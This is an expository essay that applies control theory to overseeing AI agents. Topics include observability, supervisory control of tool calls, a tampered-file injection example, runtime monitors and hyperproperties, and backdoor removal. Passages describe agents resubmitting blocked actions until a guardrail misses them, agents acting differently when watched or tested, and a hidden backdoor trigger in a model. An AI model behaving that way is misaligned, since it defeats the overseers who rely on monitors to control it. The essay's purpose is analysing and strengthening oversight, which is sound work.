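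Teel and Praly (1994), in *Global stabilizability and observability imply semi-global stabilizability by output feedback*, make the strongest assumption precise by requiring a formula that gives the current state in terms of the output, the input and finitely many of their time derivatives, whatever the input. They also require a smooth rule that would stabilize the system from every starting state if the controller could measure the state. Under these assumptions, for any bounded region of starting states, some output feedback stabilizes the system from every state in it.

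Their controller estimates the derivatives of the output and feeds them into the formula. A larger gain makes the estimates converge faster but can produce huge errors at first. The controller therefore limits the size of its state estimate, because the true state cannot leave a known region so soon. Teel and Praly say that the high gain leaves the practical value of their controller unclear. Their result also cannot cover all starting states with one controller. They cite the system dx₁/dt = x₂, dx₂/dt = x₂ⁿ + u with output x₁, where n is 3 or more, which no continuous controller with finite memory can stabilize from every starting state. The state of a nonlinear system can grow without limit in a finite time, possibly before the estimate is accurate enough for the controller to stop it.

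The strongest assumption is that the system is observable under every input. *Output feedback stabilization of non-uniformly observable systems* (2022) notes that this typically fails when a nonlinear system has no more outputs than inputs, including the common case of one input and one output. But almost all nonlinear systems are observable under zero input, and two more recent results require only that.

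Brivadis and Sacchelli (2022), in *Output feedback stabilization … by means of a switched Kalman-like observer*, study single-input, single-output systems that are linear in the state once the input is fixed. They assume that the system is observable under zero input and that a known rule would stabilize it if the controller could measure the state. The controller first applies zero input for a set time while it estimates the state, and then steers using the estimate. While steering, it keeps computing a measure of how well recent outputs determine the state. If this measure falls too low, the controller returns to zero input and estimates again. Near the target the steering inputs are small, and a system that is observable under zero input is also observable under small enough inputs. The controller therefore switches only finitely often, and the state converges to the target itself.

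Andrieu and colleagues extend the idea to analytic systems without using separate phases. At the start of each short interval, their controller computes the input it would normally apply, then varies it during the interval according to a fixed pattern called a control template. The template keeps the system observable however the controller scales or rotates it, so each input steers the system and also allows its state to be determined. An analytic system has such a template exactly when it is observable under zero input. But their method requires a control rule based on the measured state that brings the system to the target exponentially fast, while Teel and Praly require only eventual convergence.

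### Seeing the state while holding it at the target

Neither result covers Coron's example, because the system becomes unobservable under the input that would hold it at the target. To keep x at zero, a controller must eventually reduce its input to zero, and then it can no longer distinguish a small positive x from a small negative one.

The information fades quickly as the point nears the target. If the point is at a or −a and the controller pushes it by p, the two possible readings differ by 4ap. At a distance of 1, a push of 0.5 separates them by 2. At a distance of 0.1, a push of 0.05 separates them by only 0.02, which sensor noise might hide. Larger pushes would keep the readings apart, but the system would never settle. Hyungbo Shim and Andrew Teel accepted this tradeoff in 2003. Their controller regularly applies a fixed input that makes the system observable, and it guarantees only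 that the state ends up within a chosen small distance of the target.

Some systems avoid the conflict because of how they move without input. Brivadis and colleagues consider a point in the plane that circles zero at a constant speed, with a sensor that measures only its distance from zero. Without input, that distance never changes, so the sensor gives no information about the angle. Even so, a time-invariant controller can stabilize this system from any bounded region. The error in its state estimate never grows, whatever the input, and a small extra term in the control rule keeps the input informative until both the state and the estimate reach zero. In three dimensions, the same kind of motion has an axis along which the point does not move without input, and the obstruction from Coron's example returns.

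Sacchelli and colleagues also use an estimation error that cannot grow. For systems like the Ćuk converter, they need only detectability under zero input and a control rule that would stabilize the system if the state were measured. Periods when the sensor provides little information therefore do no harm, because the estimate doesn't get worse. Their theorem shows that, as in the linear case, a controller can stabilize this class of nonlinear systems even if the outputs don't determine the whole state.

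Premise 2 therefore remains false as a general claim, but nonlinear systems make it harder to say what "can determine the state from what it measures" means. An overseer who can apply test inputs may be able to determine the state when one who only reads logs cannot. Relying on test inputs assumes that the system responds to them as it would to any other input, which may not hold for AI models that react to being tested.

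Test inputs can also push a system outside its acceptable region. The alternating controller takes the point from 1 to 2 before bringing it to zero, so it would break a rule that the point stay between -1.5 and 1.5. A first push of 0.1 would keep the point within that range and still give different readings, 1.21 or 0.81, if the sensor is accurate enough to tell them apart.

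## What must a supervisor see in order to forbid the right actions?

The controllers in the last two sections steered quantities such as speed and position towards a target. An overseer of an AI agent, a model that acts by calling tools such as a file reader or an email program, often only has to allow or block each action the agent proposes. A branch of control theory from the 1980s deals with such decisions. Its central result on hidden events is that a supervisor has to tell two histories apart only if the rule it enforces requires different decisions after them.

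### Systems as sequences of events

*The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1989) describes a system by the set of event sequences it can produce. A factory machine, for example, can start a job, finish it, break down and return from repair, in certain orders. The supervisor can forbid some events, called controllable events, such as starting a job, but not others, such as a breakdown. After each event, the supervisor decides which controllable events to permit next, while all uncontrollable events remain permitted. One of the permitted events then occurs, but the supervisor doesn't choose which.

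A supervisor only removes options, unlike the driver of a car, who supplies every movement of the steering wheel. The supervisor doesn't need to know why the system produces one permitted event rather than another, which is useful when the system is a learned policy that nobody fully understands.

*Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (2026) applies this theory to agents built on language models. The language model proposes a tool call, and a program between the model and its tools executes the call only if it passes a set of checks. Tool results and human decisions are the events the program cannot refuse. In the classical theory a forbidden event doesn't happen, but an agent receives a refusal as an error message and may propose again. The safety guarantee assumes that the program's model of the system stays accurate and that no action bypasses the program.

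The supervisor needs memory of earlier steps, because the same tool call can be harmless after one history and harmful after another. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) observes that a single tool call rarely violates anything, and that violations arise from how several steps combine. For example, reading a customer's record and sending an email are both ordinary actions, but emailing that record to a stranger is a violation.

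### When a supervisor can enforce a rule exactly

Let L be the set of sequences that the system can produce, including unfinished ones. A rule is a set K of sequences from L that the overseer accepts, along with all their beginnings. A supervisor enforces K if the supervised system can produce every sequence in K and no others. Blocking everything would usually fail to enforce K, because the system could no longer produce every sequence in it.

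If the supervisor sees every event, it can enforce K exactly when K is controllable, meaning that no uncontrollable event can take an accepted sequence outside K. A rule that lets a machine start work but forbids it to break down is not controllable, because the supervisor cannot prevent breakdowns.

Often the supervisor doesn't see every event. Two histories look alike to it if the same visible events remain, in the same order, once the invisible ones are deleted. Feng Lin and Murray Wonham dealt with this case in *On observability of discrete-event systems* (1988). They called a rule K observable if it never demands different decisions after histories that look alike. More precisely, there must be no two lookalike histories s and s′ in K and no event e such that:

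- s followed by e is in K;
- s′ followed by e is possible but outside K.

Lin and Wonham proved that a supervisor can enforce a specification K exactly if and only if K is both controllable and observable. *On the history of diagnosability and opacity in discrete event systems* (Lafortune, Lin and Hadjicostis, 2018) traces how later work built on this theorem.

To prove the theorem, suppose K is not observable. Then the supervisor has received the same information after s and after s′, so it must make the same decision about e. Permitting e lets the system break the rule after s′, while forbidding it rules out an acceptable continuation of s.

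Suppose K is controllable and observable, and after each visible sequence the supervisor permits every event that keeps at least one of the lookalike histories inside K, plus all uncontrollable events. An event that is acceptable after one of these histories can't break the rule after another, because K is observable, and the uncontrollable events can't break it because K is controllable.

"Observable" here describes a rule together with a set of sensors, whereas Kalman's term describes a system's state. *Observability of Discrete Event Dynamic Systems* (1990) defines a state version for event sequences, in which a system is observable if an observer regularly regains perfect knowledge of its current state, with a bounded number of transitions in between. A supervisor often doesn't need this kind of observability. The rule "never send an email" is observable even if the supervisor has no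 sensors, because the supervisor makes the same decision after every history. Premise 2, that a controller must be able to determine the state, is therefore false for these systems too.

### The tampered file

Suppose an agent begins each task by reading a file and then sends a report. Somebody may have tampered with the file to mislead the agent, and the supervisor wants to block the report only in that case. The supervisor can block any report, but it can't see whether the file was tampered with, and the reports look the same either way.

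There are five possible histories:

- nothing has happened yet;
- the agent has read a clean file;
- the agent has read a tampered file;
- the agent has read a clean file and sent a report;
- the agent has read a tampered file and sent a report.

The rule accepts all of them except the last. The rule is controllable, because the only way to break it is to send a report, which the supervisor can forbid. But it is not observable, because reading a clean file and reading a tampered one look the same to the supervisor, and sending a report is acceptable after only one of them. No supervisor can therefore enforce this rule exactly, however much memory or computing power it has.

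A new sensor would solve the problem, such as a program that compares the file's checksum, a short code computed from its contents, with that of a trusted copy. The supervisor could then see when the agent had read a tampered file, which would make the rule observable. This sensor examines the file and needs no access to the agent's internals. Reading the agent's activations might reveal what the file said, but not necessarily whether somebody had altered it.

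*Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes CaMeL, one of the existing defences for agents, which keeps trusted instructions separate from untrusted data and restricts how information can flow through tools. If a supervisor can see that a report draws on an untrusted file, it can treat that report differently.

Without a new sensor, the overseer could block every report. This stricter rule is observable and stops every bad report, but it also blocks the good ones. If 1 file in 100 has been tampered with, the overseer loses 99 good reports for each bad one stopped. If 1 in 1,000 has, it loses 999. In general, it loses (1 − p)/p, where p is the share of files tampered with. At 1 in 100, blocking everything is worthwhile only if a bad report does more than 99 times as much harm as a good report does good. That might be true of reports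 that trigger large payments, but probably not of routine summaries.

Blocking reports at random doesn't improve this ratio. A supervisor that blocks half of all reports stops half of the bad ones and loses half of the good ones, so the ratio is still 99 to 1. Deng, Yang and Qiu (2018), in *Supervisory Control of Probabilistic Discrete Event Systems under Partial Observation*, studied supervisors that choose randomly among possible decisions, with probabilities that depend on their observations. They proved that such a supervisor can achieve a given probabilistic specification exactly when the specification meets probabilistic versions of controllability and observability.

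An imperfect sensor can help a great deal, although it doesn't allow exact enforcement. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 files have been tampered with, and a detector flags 95% of the tampered files and 2% of the clean ones. If the supervisor blocks the report on each flagged file, it blocks 95 bad reports and 198 good ones, or about two good reports for each bad one, and lets 5 bad reports through.

These figures assume one attempt per report. If the agent can resubmit a blocked report, and the detector's errors are independent across attempts, a bad report has about a 40% chance of getting through within ten attempts. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) argues that once blocking an action changes what an agent does next, guardrail designers need methods for sequential decisions instead of a fixed curve of detections against false alarms.

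### When the rule has to change

Ramadge and Wonham show that when a supervisor sees every event, a rule that is not controllable always has a single largest controllable part. The designer can enforce that part, and no other safe choice would permit more. When the supervisor cannot see some events, there may be no single best choice.

The tampered file shows why. Suppose the supervisor can also stop the agent from opening tampered files by turning on a setting that makes the file system refuse any file without a valid signature. The overseer then has two enforceable options. The agent may read any file but send no reports, or it may read only clean files and send reports freely. Each option permits something that the other forbids. A rule permitting everything that either option allows would be the original rule, which no supervisor can enforce. Under the second option, the supervisor forbids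 an event that it never sees, relying on the signature check to tell the files apart.

Designers can get a unique answer by using a stricter condition than observability, such as normality, which requires that the visible events alone determine whether a history is acceptable. A normal rule never forbids an invisible event. In the file example, the largest normal part of the rule lets the agent read anything and blocks every report.

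Normality can be more restrictive than necessary. In *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages*, Cai, Zhang and Wonham (2013) proposed relative observability, a condition weaker than normality but stronger than observability. They test each candidate rule against a fixed, larger set of histories, which guarantees that a largest acceptable part exists. Relative observability generally permits more than normality does, as it did in their models of a guideway and of automated factory vehicles, but the two conditions give the same answer in the file example.

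A missing sensor can also have only a modest effect on performance. In one of Ramadge and Wonham's examples, two vehicles travel along a one-way track with four sections and must never be in the same section at once. One of the crossings between sections has no detector. The supervisor they computed holds the second vehicle at the station until the first has entered the last section, which delays the second vehicle but still lets it complete the trip.

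Checking whether a rule is observable is much easier than finding a good supervisor. According to a lecture handout by Klaus Schmidt, the time the check takes grows with the number of states in the system model and with the square of the number in the rule model. Zhang and Cai (2017) note in *Supervisor Localization for Large-Scale Discrete-Event Systems under Partial Observation* that computing a supervisor when some events are invisible is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. The number of states can grow exponentially with the number of components, so even the observability check may be impractical for a large system.

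### Forcing events

An overseer sometimes has to make something happen, such as an emergency shutdown. Reniers and Cai (2024), in *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing*, extended the theory to supervisors that can force certain events. A forced event pre-empts whatever else was about to happen, including events the supervisor could not have forbidden. They assumed the supervisor sees everything and showed that a single least restrictive supervisor then exists.

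Tong and Cai (2026), in *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation*, removed that assumption. They studied supervisors that can force events but not forbid them, and proved that such a supervisor can enforce a rule exactly if and only if the rule is "forcing consistent". This means that for each visible sequence there is one set F of forcible events that suits every accepted history behind it:

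- If some event in F can happen next, the acceptable next events are exactly the events in F that can happen.
- If no event in F can happen next, every possible next event is acceptable.

Suppose the supervisor can't block reports but can force the agent to quarantine the file. Forcing a quarantine after every read also prevents the good reports, and never forcing one lets the bad reports go out, so no choice of F enforces the original rule.

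A "restore" command could replace quarantine. It would return an altered file to its original version and have no effect on a clean one, so the supervisor could issue it after every read without knowing which files had been tampered with. The command would pre-empt the agent's report only when the file needed restoring, and the agent could safely send the report afterwards. The same idea appeared in the nonlinear case, where indistinguishable states had to share an input that brings them all to the target.

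Tong and Cai also showed that combining two forcing-consistent rules, or taking only what they have in common, can produce a rule that is not forcing consistent. There may therefore be several least restrictive supervisors, none of which permits everything the others do. They did not cover supervisors that can both force and forbid, which they left for later work.

### Discovering a hidden fault later

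An overseer who can't prevent a bad event may still be able to detect it afterward. *Diagnosability of discrete-event systems* (Sampath, Sengupta, Lafortune and colleagues, 1995) gives a precise condition for when this is possible. The work grew out of heating and ventilation systems, where engineers had to infer faults such as a stuck valve from a few sensors.

A hidden fault is diagnosable if there is a fixed number n such that, whenever the fault occurs, an observer can be certain of it within n events, because every history that fits the visible events by then contains the fault. Engineers can test for this by searching a model for two runs that produce the same visible events, one that contains the fault and continues indefinitely, and one without the fault. If no such pair exists, the fault is diagnosable. As Lafortune and colleagues recount, researchers showed in the early 2000s that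 this test takes only polynomial time.

Suppose that reading a tampered file always causes a visible database error within the agent's next three actions, and that reading a clean file never does. The tampering is then diagnosable, but if the agent sends its report immediately, the error appears too late for the supervisor to block the report. If the report can wait, the supervisor can hold it for three actions and release it if no error appears. This delays the 99 good reports but doesn't block them. If the report can't wait, the supervisor can still retract a bad one once the error appears, which is oversight after the event in Manheim and Homewood's sense.

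Opacity is roughly the opposite of diagnosability. Security researchers use the term to describe systems that keep a secret from an outside observer. A system is opaque if every run that involves the secret looks the same to that observer as some run that doesn't. In the original file example, tampering is opaque to the supervisor because every run with a tampered file looks the same as some run with a clean file.

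A system can also be neither diagnosable nor opaque. It is not diagnosable if even one faulty run can stay hidden indefinitely, but it is opaque only if every secret run looks the same to the observer as some non-secret run. For example, if some tampered files cause a database error and others never do, an overseer would catch some tampering but could never conclude from the absence of an error that a file was clean.

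Opacity also depends on who is observing. Lafortune and colleagues describe supervisors that block some events to keep a secret from outsiders and that may see more events than the outsiders do. Similarly, an AI company could hide customers' data from the public while its own monitoring program sees enough to detect misuse.

### Rules that a single run cannot settle

The theorems so far assume a model of what the system can do. Many security programs have no such model. They watch a program run and stop it just before it breaks a rule. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a monitor of this kind can enforce. He found three limits:

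1. The monitor judges each run by itself, so the rule can't depend on what happens in other runs.
2. The monitor can't count on later events to put things right, because the run might end at any moment. Once a run has broken the rule, no continuation can make it acceptable.
3. The monitor can reject a run only after a finite number of steps, so every violation must show up by some definite point.

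Rules that meet all three conditions are called safety properties. Each prohibits some specified bad thing from ever happening. In Schneider's example, a program must not send messages after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and it stops any attempt to send in the second state.

"Every request gets an answer within ten seconds" is a safety property, because a violation is clear after ten seconds. "Every request eventually gets an answer" is not, because the answer might still come however long the request has waited. But a monitor that can only stop the program can't make an answer arrive in time, so not every safety property is enforceable. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues address this by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, much as Ramadge and Wonham separate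 controllable from uncontrollable events.

Some important rules fail the first of Schneider's conditions because checking them requires comparing runs. One is "the agent behaves the same whether or not it is watched". If an agent files an honest report while it is watched, that run could have come from an agent that is always honest or from one that is honest only when watched. Watching one run, however closely, cannot establish that the rule holds.

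*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) develops a general theory of such rules. An ordinary rule is a set of acceptable runs, and a system satisfies it if all of the system's runs belong to that set. A hyperproperty is a set of acceptable systems, each represented by the set of all its possible runs. One example is noninterference, which requires that the actions of users with secret clearance do not affect what other users see. If we replace the secret actions with whether the agent is being watched, noninterference becomes the rule about watched and unwatched behaviour.

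Blocking actions can cause a system to violate a hyperproperty. In one of Clarkson and Schneider's examples, a program may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so they reveal nothing about it. If a supervisor left the program only the option of outputting the secret bit, every output would reveal the secret. By contrast, blocking actions never makes a system violate a safety property.

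A monitor could enforce a stricter rule that guarantees the same behaviour in both conditions, for instance by allowing only one fixed sequence of actions. This would be another blanket restriction, and it would remove most of the agent's usefulness.

The other approach is to compare runs. If a deterministic agent behaves differently in two runs that differ only in whether it is watched, those runs refute the rule. If the agent chooses its actions partly at random, as language models usually do, an overseer has to compare how often each behaviour occurs over many runs. The overseer also needs runs that the agent takes to be unwatched, which are difficult to arrange with models that can recognise a test. Even a long series of matching runs would leave some situations untested, so establishing the rule for all situations requires an argument about how the agent works.

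## How little can a controller know and still succeed?

A controller's knowledge of a system depends on its measurements of the state, its model of how the state changes, and the rate at which it receives information. Having one of these does not guarantee the others. A thermostat measures a room's temperature without any model of the room, while a crew steering a distant spacecraft has an excellent model of its motion but may receive data very slowly. The linear controllers described so far knew the matrices A, B and C and received every reading exactly, but both assumptions can be weakened a great deal.

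### How many bits per step

Take the growing variable from the earlier example by itself:

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t)

Suppose the controller knows this equation and knows that x starts between −1 and 1. Every three steps, a sensor sends it a single bit, which tells it whether x is positive or negative. The controller can then work in rounds:

1. If x is positive, it lies between 0 and 1. The controller treats it as 0.5 and applies u = −0.6, which would bring 0.5 exactly to zero. If x is negative, the controller applies u = 0.6.
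2. The controller's guess was wrong by at most 0.5, and that error grows by a fifth, so x now lies between −0.6 and 0.6.
3. The controller does nothing for two steps, and the limit grows to 0.864.

The next round starts with a smaller range and uses proportionally smaller inputs. After 20 rounds x is within 0.054 of zero, although the controller has received only the sign of x. If the bit came every four steps instead, the limit would reach 1.037 by the end of the first round and more than double in 20 rounds.

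No method works if the controller receives only one bit every four steps. After T steps it has received one of at most 2^(T/4) possible messages, so there are at most that many sequences of inputs it can have applied. Starting values that produce the same message get the same inputs, so the gaps between them grow by a fifth at each step. The starting range has length 2, so at least one message covers starting values that span 2/2^(T/4) or more. By step T that span has grown to at least 2 × 1.009ᵀ, which increases without limit.

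The data-rate theorem generalises this calculation. To stabilise a linear system, a channel must carry more bits per step than the sum of log₂|λ| over the unstable eigenvalues λ. Here log₂ 1.2 is 0.263, which lies between a quarter and a third. Eigenvalues smaller than 1 in magnitude add nothing, so the two-variable system with eigenvalues 1.2 and 0.5 has the same threshold. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) credits Tatikonda and Mitter, among others, with general versions of the theorem, and Nair and Evans with a version for noisy systems. The system must still be detectable, because no number of bits helps if the sensor does not respond to the growing part.

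A rate just above the minimum gives only loose control. Suppose a disturbance also shifts x by up to 0.01 at every step. The method above can then guarantee only that x ends up within about 0.27 of zero with one bit every three steps, compared with within 0.025 with one bit at every step.

Control is also harder over an unreliable channel. If a channel loses half of all messages at random, any given run of ten messages has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being lost, and x can grow sixfold during that run. Sahai and Mitter show in *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* that over many noisy channels, including this one, the chance of x exceeding a limit m falls no faster than a power of m. Doubling the limit therefore at best divides the chance by a fixed number, so very large values of x are more likely than under, say, a normal distribution.

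A controller also needs a higher data rate when its model of the system is imprecise. Suppose the controller knows that x is between 0.5 and 1. If x grows by a factor of exactly 1.3, the next value lies between 0.65 and 1.3, a range of length 0.65. If the controller knows only that the factor is between 1.1 and 1.3, the next value lies between 0.55 and 1.3, a range of length 0.75, and the controller needs more information to narrow it down. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) derives limits on the data rate for this situation and gives an encoding of the readings that achieves the lowest possible rate when there is one state variable.

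### Requisite variety

The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby had used a similar count in the 1950s for his law of requisite variety, which limits what a regulator can achieve with a given number of responses. Suppose 12 disturbances can hit a system and, under any one response, each leads to a different outcome. A regulator with 3 responses must use at least one of them for 4 or more disturbances, so at least 4 outcomes remain possible. To guarantee a single outcome, it would need 12 responses.

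In the proof of the data-rate theorem, the starting values correspond to the disturbances and the sequences of inputs to the responses. The two cases differ because an unstable system keeps magnifying small differences, so the controller needs new information for as long as it operates. Without that information, having many possible responses doesn't help. For example, a regulator that has 100 possible responses but receives only one bit can choose between only two of them.

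Ashby's law assumes that different disturbances lead to different outcomes under the same response. If a system evens out disturbances by itself, as the halving variable x₂ does, a regulator can succeed with fewer responses. The law sets a minimum number of responses but does not require a regulator to determine the system's state.

### What the good regulator theorem proves

People who think every controller must contain a model of what it controls often cite a theorem from *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970). The theorem concerns a single round of regulation. An event S happens in the system with known probabilities, the regulator makes a response R, and the two together determine an outcome Z. A regulator is optimal if it minimizes the entropy of Z, a measure of how unpredictable the outcome is. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest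 optimal regulator always makes the same response to the same event, so R is a function of S.

Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes responds to the same event in two ways that lead to different outcomes. It could use the response with the more common outcome more often. This would make the outcomes more uneven and so reduce their entropy, which means the regulator wasn't optimal. All the responses an optimal regulator uses for one event must therefore lead to the same outcome, so using only one of them would work equally well.

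Conant and Ashby use "model" to mean only this function from events to responses. A regulator that responds to every event in the same way also has such a function. Despite the stronger claim in their paper's title, they acknowledge that "not all optimal regulators are models of their regulands", and add that the exceptions are needlessly complex.

*Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) points out that the theorem's proof gives the regulator perfect information about the system's state, S. The theorem therefore assumes that the regulator can determine the state, so it cannot be used to prove that regulators need to. The theorem also defines success as a low-entropy outcome, which is strange. In the discussion of Wentworth's piece, one reader imagines a regulator that could clean streets full of rubbish, but not reliably. If it does nothing, the streets are always full of rubbish,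 and the regulator counts as optimal because the outcome is perfectly predictable. Another reader replies that Conant and Ashby meant "regulator" in the sense of making things regular and never claimed that low entropy was good.

Wentworth repairs the theorem by splitting the regulator's information into two parts. The regulator first receives some data, stores a summary of it, and later receives more data before it acts. The summary must contain a model if four conditions hold:

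- the regulator makes the best possible decisions, judged by expected utility;
- information arrives in at least two stages, so the regulator has to store some of it;
- the regulator stores as little information as it can;
- the later data can pose many different problems, enough that any two different beliefs about the system would call for different decisions in at least one of them.

Under these conditions, the summary is equivalent to the probabilities of the system's possible states, given the early data. For example, suppose a farmer reads a weather report in the morning and leaves a note for a partner, who will be offered insurance against rain in the afternoon. If the price could be anything, the note has to give the exact probability of rain. If the price is always the same, the note only has to say "buy" or "don't buy". Even with the exact probability, the partner doesn't know whether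 it will rain. A regulator can therefore satisfy Wentworth's theorem while remaining very uncertain about the state.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, call an agent a good regulator if, from some set of starting conditions, the agent and its environment together stay within acceptable limits forever. They prove that an outside observer can always interpret a good regulator's internal states as beliefs about the environment, which the agent updates consistently as its sensors receive input. These beliefs are sets of possibilities, without probabilities, and they may be trivial. For example, a heater that is always on, in a room that it happens to keep between 19 and 25 °C, has only one internal state. The observer can read that state as an unchanging belief that the temperature is somewhere in this range. Every good regulator has a model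 in this sense, but the theorem doesn't require the model to be detailed, and different observers may attribute different beliefs to the same agent.

### What the internal model principle requires a controller to copy

Control theory has a more specific result, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved for linear systems in 1976. Cruise control shows the idea. Let e be the difference between a car's speed and the target speed, and let d be the effect of a steady slope, which the controller doesn't measure:

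e(t+1) = e(t) + u(t) + d

The rule u = −0.5e leaves a permanent error of 2d, where the correction exactly balances the slope. To remove the error, the controller can keep a running total q, adding 0.1e to it at each step, and apply u = −0.5e − q. The error then goes to zero and q settles at d. If the road rose and fell in regular waves instead of keeping a constant slope, a constant q would not be enough, and the controller would need an internal oscillation with the same period.

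The controller contains a copy of the source of the outside disturbance, here a single constant number, but no copy of the engine, the gearbox or the car's position. It needs this copy only if the error has to vanish completely. If the slope changes the speed by at most 1 km/h per step and an error of 2 km/h is acceptable, the rule u = −0.5e is enough.

Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, set out the assumptions behind a general version of the principle:

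1. An environment that nothing else influences disturbs the system, and the controller measures the system's whole state.
2. From any starting point, the system eventually reaches its target states and stays there.
3. Once there, the controller runs by itself, and its internal state no longer depends on what it measures.
4. In the long run, each state of the environment occurs together with exactly one state of the system and controller.

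The controller's internal state therefore changes in step with the environment's, possibly in less detail. Baltieri and colleagues find the fourth assumption hard to justify and note that many controllers violate the third. For example, a controller that holds a noisy system within a margin around its target must keep reacting to its measurements.

A version by Kai Cai and Wonham adds an assumption called observability, which rules out copies that leave out detail. Under this assumption, the sequence of the controller's internal states must be enough to determine the state of the environment. If two different environment states put the controller in the same internal state, its later states would also be the same in both cases, because the controller now runs by itself. Nobody could then use the sequence to tell the two environment states apart, so observability requires each environment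 state to have its own controller state. The assumption concerns what can be inferred about the outside disturbance from the controller's behaviour, and doesn't require anyone to see inside the system under control. The principle also can't show that a controller has to measure the system's state, because in this version the first assumption already provides that measurement.

### Stabilizing a system without a model

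Some controllers work without knowing the equations of the system at all. In 1983 the engineer Stephen Morse asked whether a simple controller could stabilize every system of the form

dx/dt = ax + qu

when it measures x but knows neither a nor q, not even whether q is positive or negative. Such a controller doesn't know whether a positive input pushes x up or down. Helmke and Prätzel-Wolters (1987) recount that Morse conjectured that no smooth controller with one memory variable could do it. Roger Nussbaum disproved the conjecture in *Some remarks on a conjecture in parameter adaptive control* (1983).

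*Adaptive Stabilization of Linear Systems Via Switching Control* (Fu and Barmish, 1986) gives a later controller of the same kind. It has one memory variable z, which grows at the rate x², and applies u = z² cos(z) x. As z grows, the factor z² cos z swings between positive and negative values of increasing size, so the controller pushes in one direction, then harder in the other, and so on. When it pushes hard enough in the right direction for long enough, x shrinks to zero, z stops growing and the controller stops switching direction.

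To prove that this always happens, divide the rate at which x² changes by the rate at which z grows. The result is 2(a + qz² cos z), which depends only on z. If z starts at zero, integrating gives

x² = x(0)² + 2az + 2q(z² sin z + 2z cos z − 2 sin z)

For large z, the z² sin z term dominates and swings further above and below zero as z grows, whatever the sign of q. But x² cannot be negative, so z cannot pass the first value at which the right-hand side reaches zero. Instead, z approaches that value, and x goes to zero. With a = 1 and x(0) = 1, for example, x peaks at about 2.3 if q is 1 and at about 7.1 if q is −1.

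The output can swing much further than this during the search. In Fu and Barmish's simulation of a related controller, also with a = 1, q = −1 and a start at 1, it peaked at 300,000. Sensor noise can also eventually make the controller push the wrong way again, because z grows with the square of the reading and even a small persistent error can keep z growing. Helmke and Prätzel-Wolters studied disturbances to the system itself and found similar bursts when z grows with an even power of the reading. In their simulations, even large oscillating disturbances had little effect under a suitable rule in which z follows the reading itself and can therefore also decrease.

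Fu and Barmish avoided the huge excursions by assuming more about the system, namely that the designer knows an upper limit on the number of state variables and a bounded range for the parameters. A finite list of control rules then contains at least one that works for each possible system. Their controller tries these rules in turn, moving on whenever the output fails to shrink fast enough, and it switches only finitely many times.

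All of these controllers still measure an output. Without a reading of x, z would never grow, the input would stay at zero and x would grow without limit. The controllers make up for the missing model by measuring continuously and trying inputs that may push the system the wrong way for a while. An overseer could not use this method where a single wrong push does irreversible harm.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

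In machine learning, a defender can sometimes correct a fault without locating it. One such fault is a backdoor, which is behaviour that somebody has hidden in a model and that only certain inputs trigger. For example, a tax authority might buy a model that flags fraudulent returns, unaware that the supplier has made it approve any return whose address is abbreviated in a secret way. Some backdoors are provably hard to detect under standard cryptographic assumptions.

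*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a defender can remove backdoors from some kinds of model without detecting them. The paper compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. The method comes from 1980s work on self-correcting programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, a user can pick a random number u, have the program compute x + u and y − u, and then have it add the two results, so that u cancels out. Each of the three calls has about a 15% chance of being wrong, so the answer is right at least 55% of the time. The most common answer over many repetitions is therefore almost certainly correct, even though the user never finds out which inputs the program gets wrong.

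The same idea works for a model that predicts a number from n input features, if the correct answer is close to a linear function of them. To get a prediction for an input x*, which an attacker may have chosen, the defender does the following:

1. Draw two random inputs that lie on a straight line with x*, in such a way that each of them, taken alone, looks like an ordinary random input.
2. Ask the model for its predictions at these two points and extend the line through them to x*. If the predictions are 7 at distance 2 from x* and 5 at distance 1, the answer at x* is 3.
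3. Repeat this many times and take the median.

The attacker can corrupt the model's answers at x* and everywhere near it, but corrupting its answers on most random inputs would ruin its average accuracy, which the defender can check. The defender doesn't need access to the model's weights, and the number of queries doesn't grow with n. But to guarantee an answer within δ of the clean one, the defender needs a model that is accurate to within δ/20n on most inputs, and an attacker can still shift the answer by up to δ.

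Goldwasser and colleagues extend the method to polynomials, for which the loss of precision grows steeply with the degree. For yes-or-no inputs, they also cover "Fourier-heavy" functions, which are sums of a limited number of simple patterns, each with a substantial weight. Examples include shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few inputs. For these functions, the defender uses queries to find out which patterns matter, then re-estimates their weights from fresh data to get an entirely new model.

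The result is guaranteed to be essentially the same as if it came from a clean source that the defender chose independently of the suspect model. It may still be wrong on a particular input, but the attacker can't choose which one, apart from the small margin in the linear and polynomial cases. The guarantee depends on the correct answers following one of these mathematical patterns and on the defender knowing how ordinary inputs are distributed. Nobody has shown that the tasks people give to language models have such a structure. *Learning Randomized Reductions* (2024) describes a program that searches for relations like the one with x + u and y − u and then verifies them formally, which might widen the range of functions that such methods can handle.

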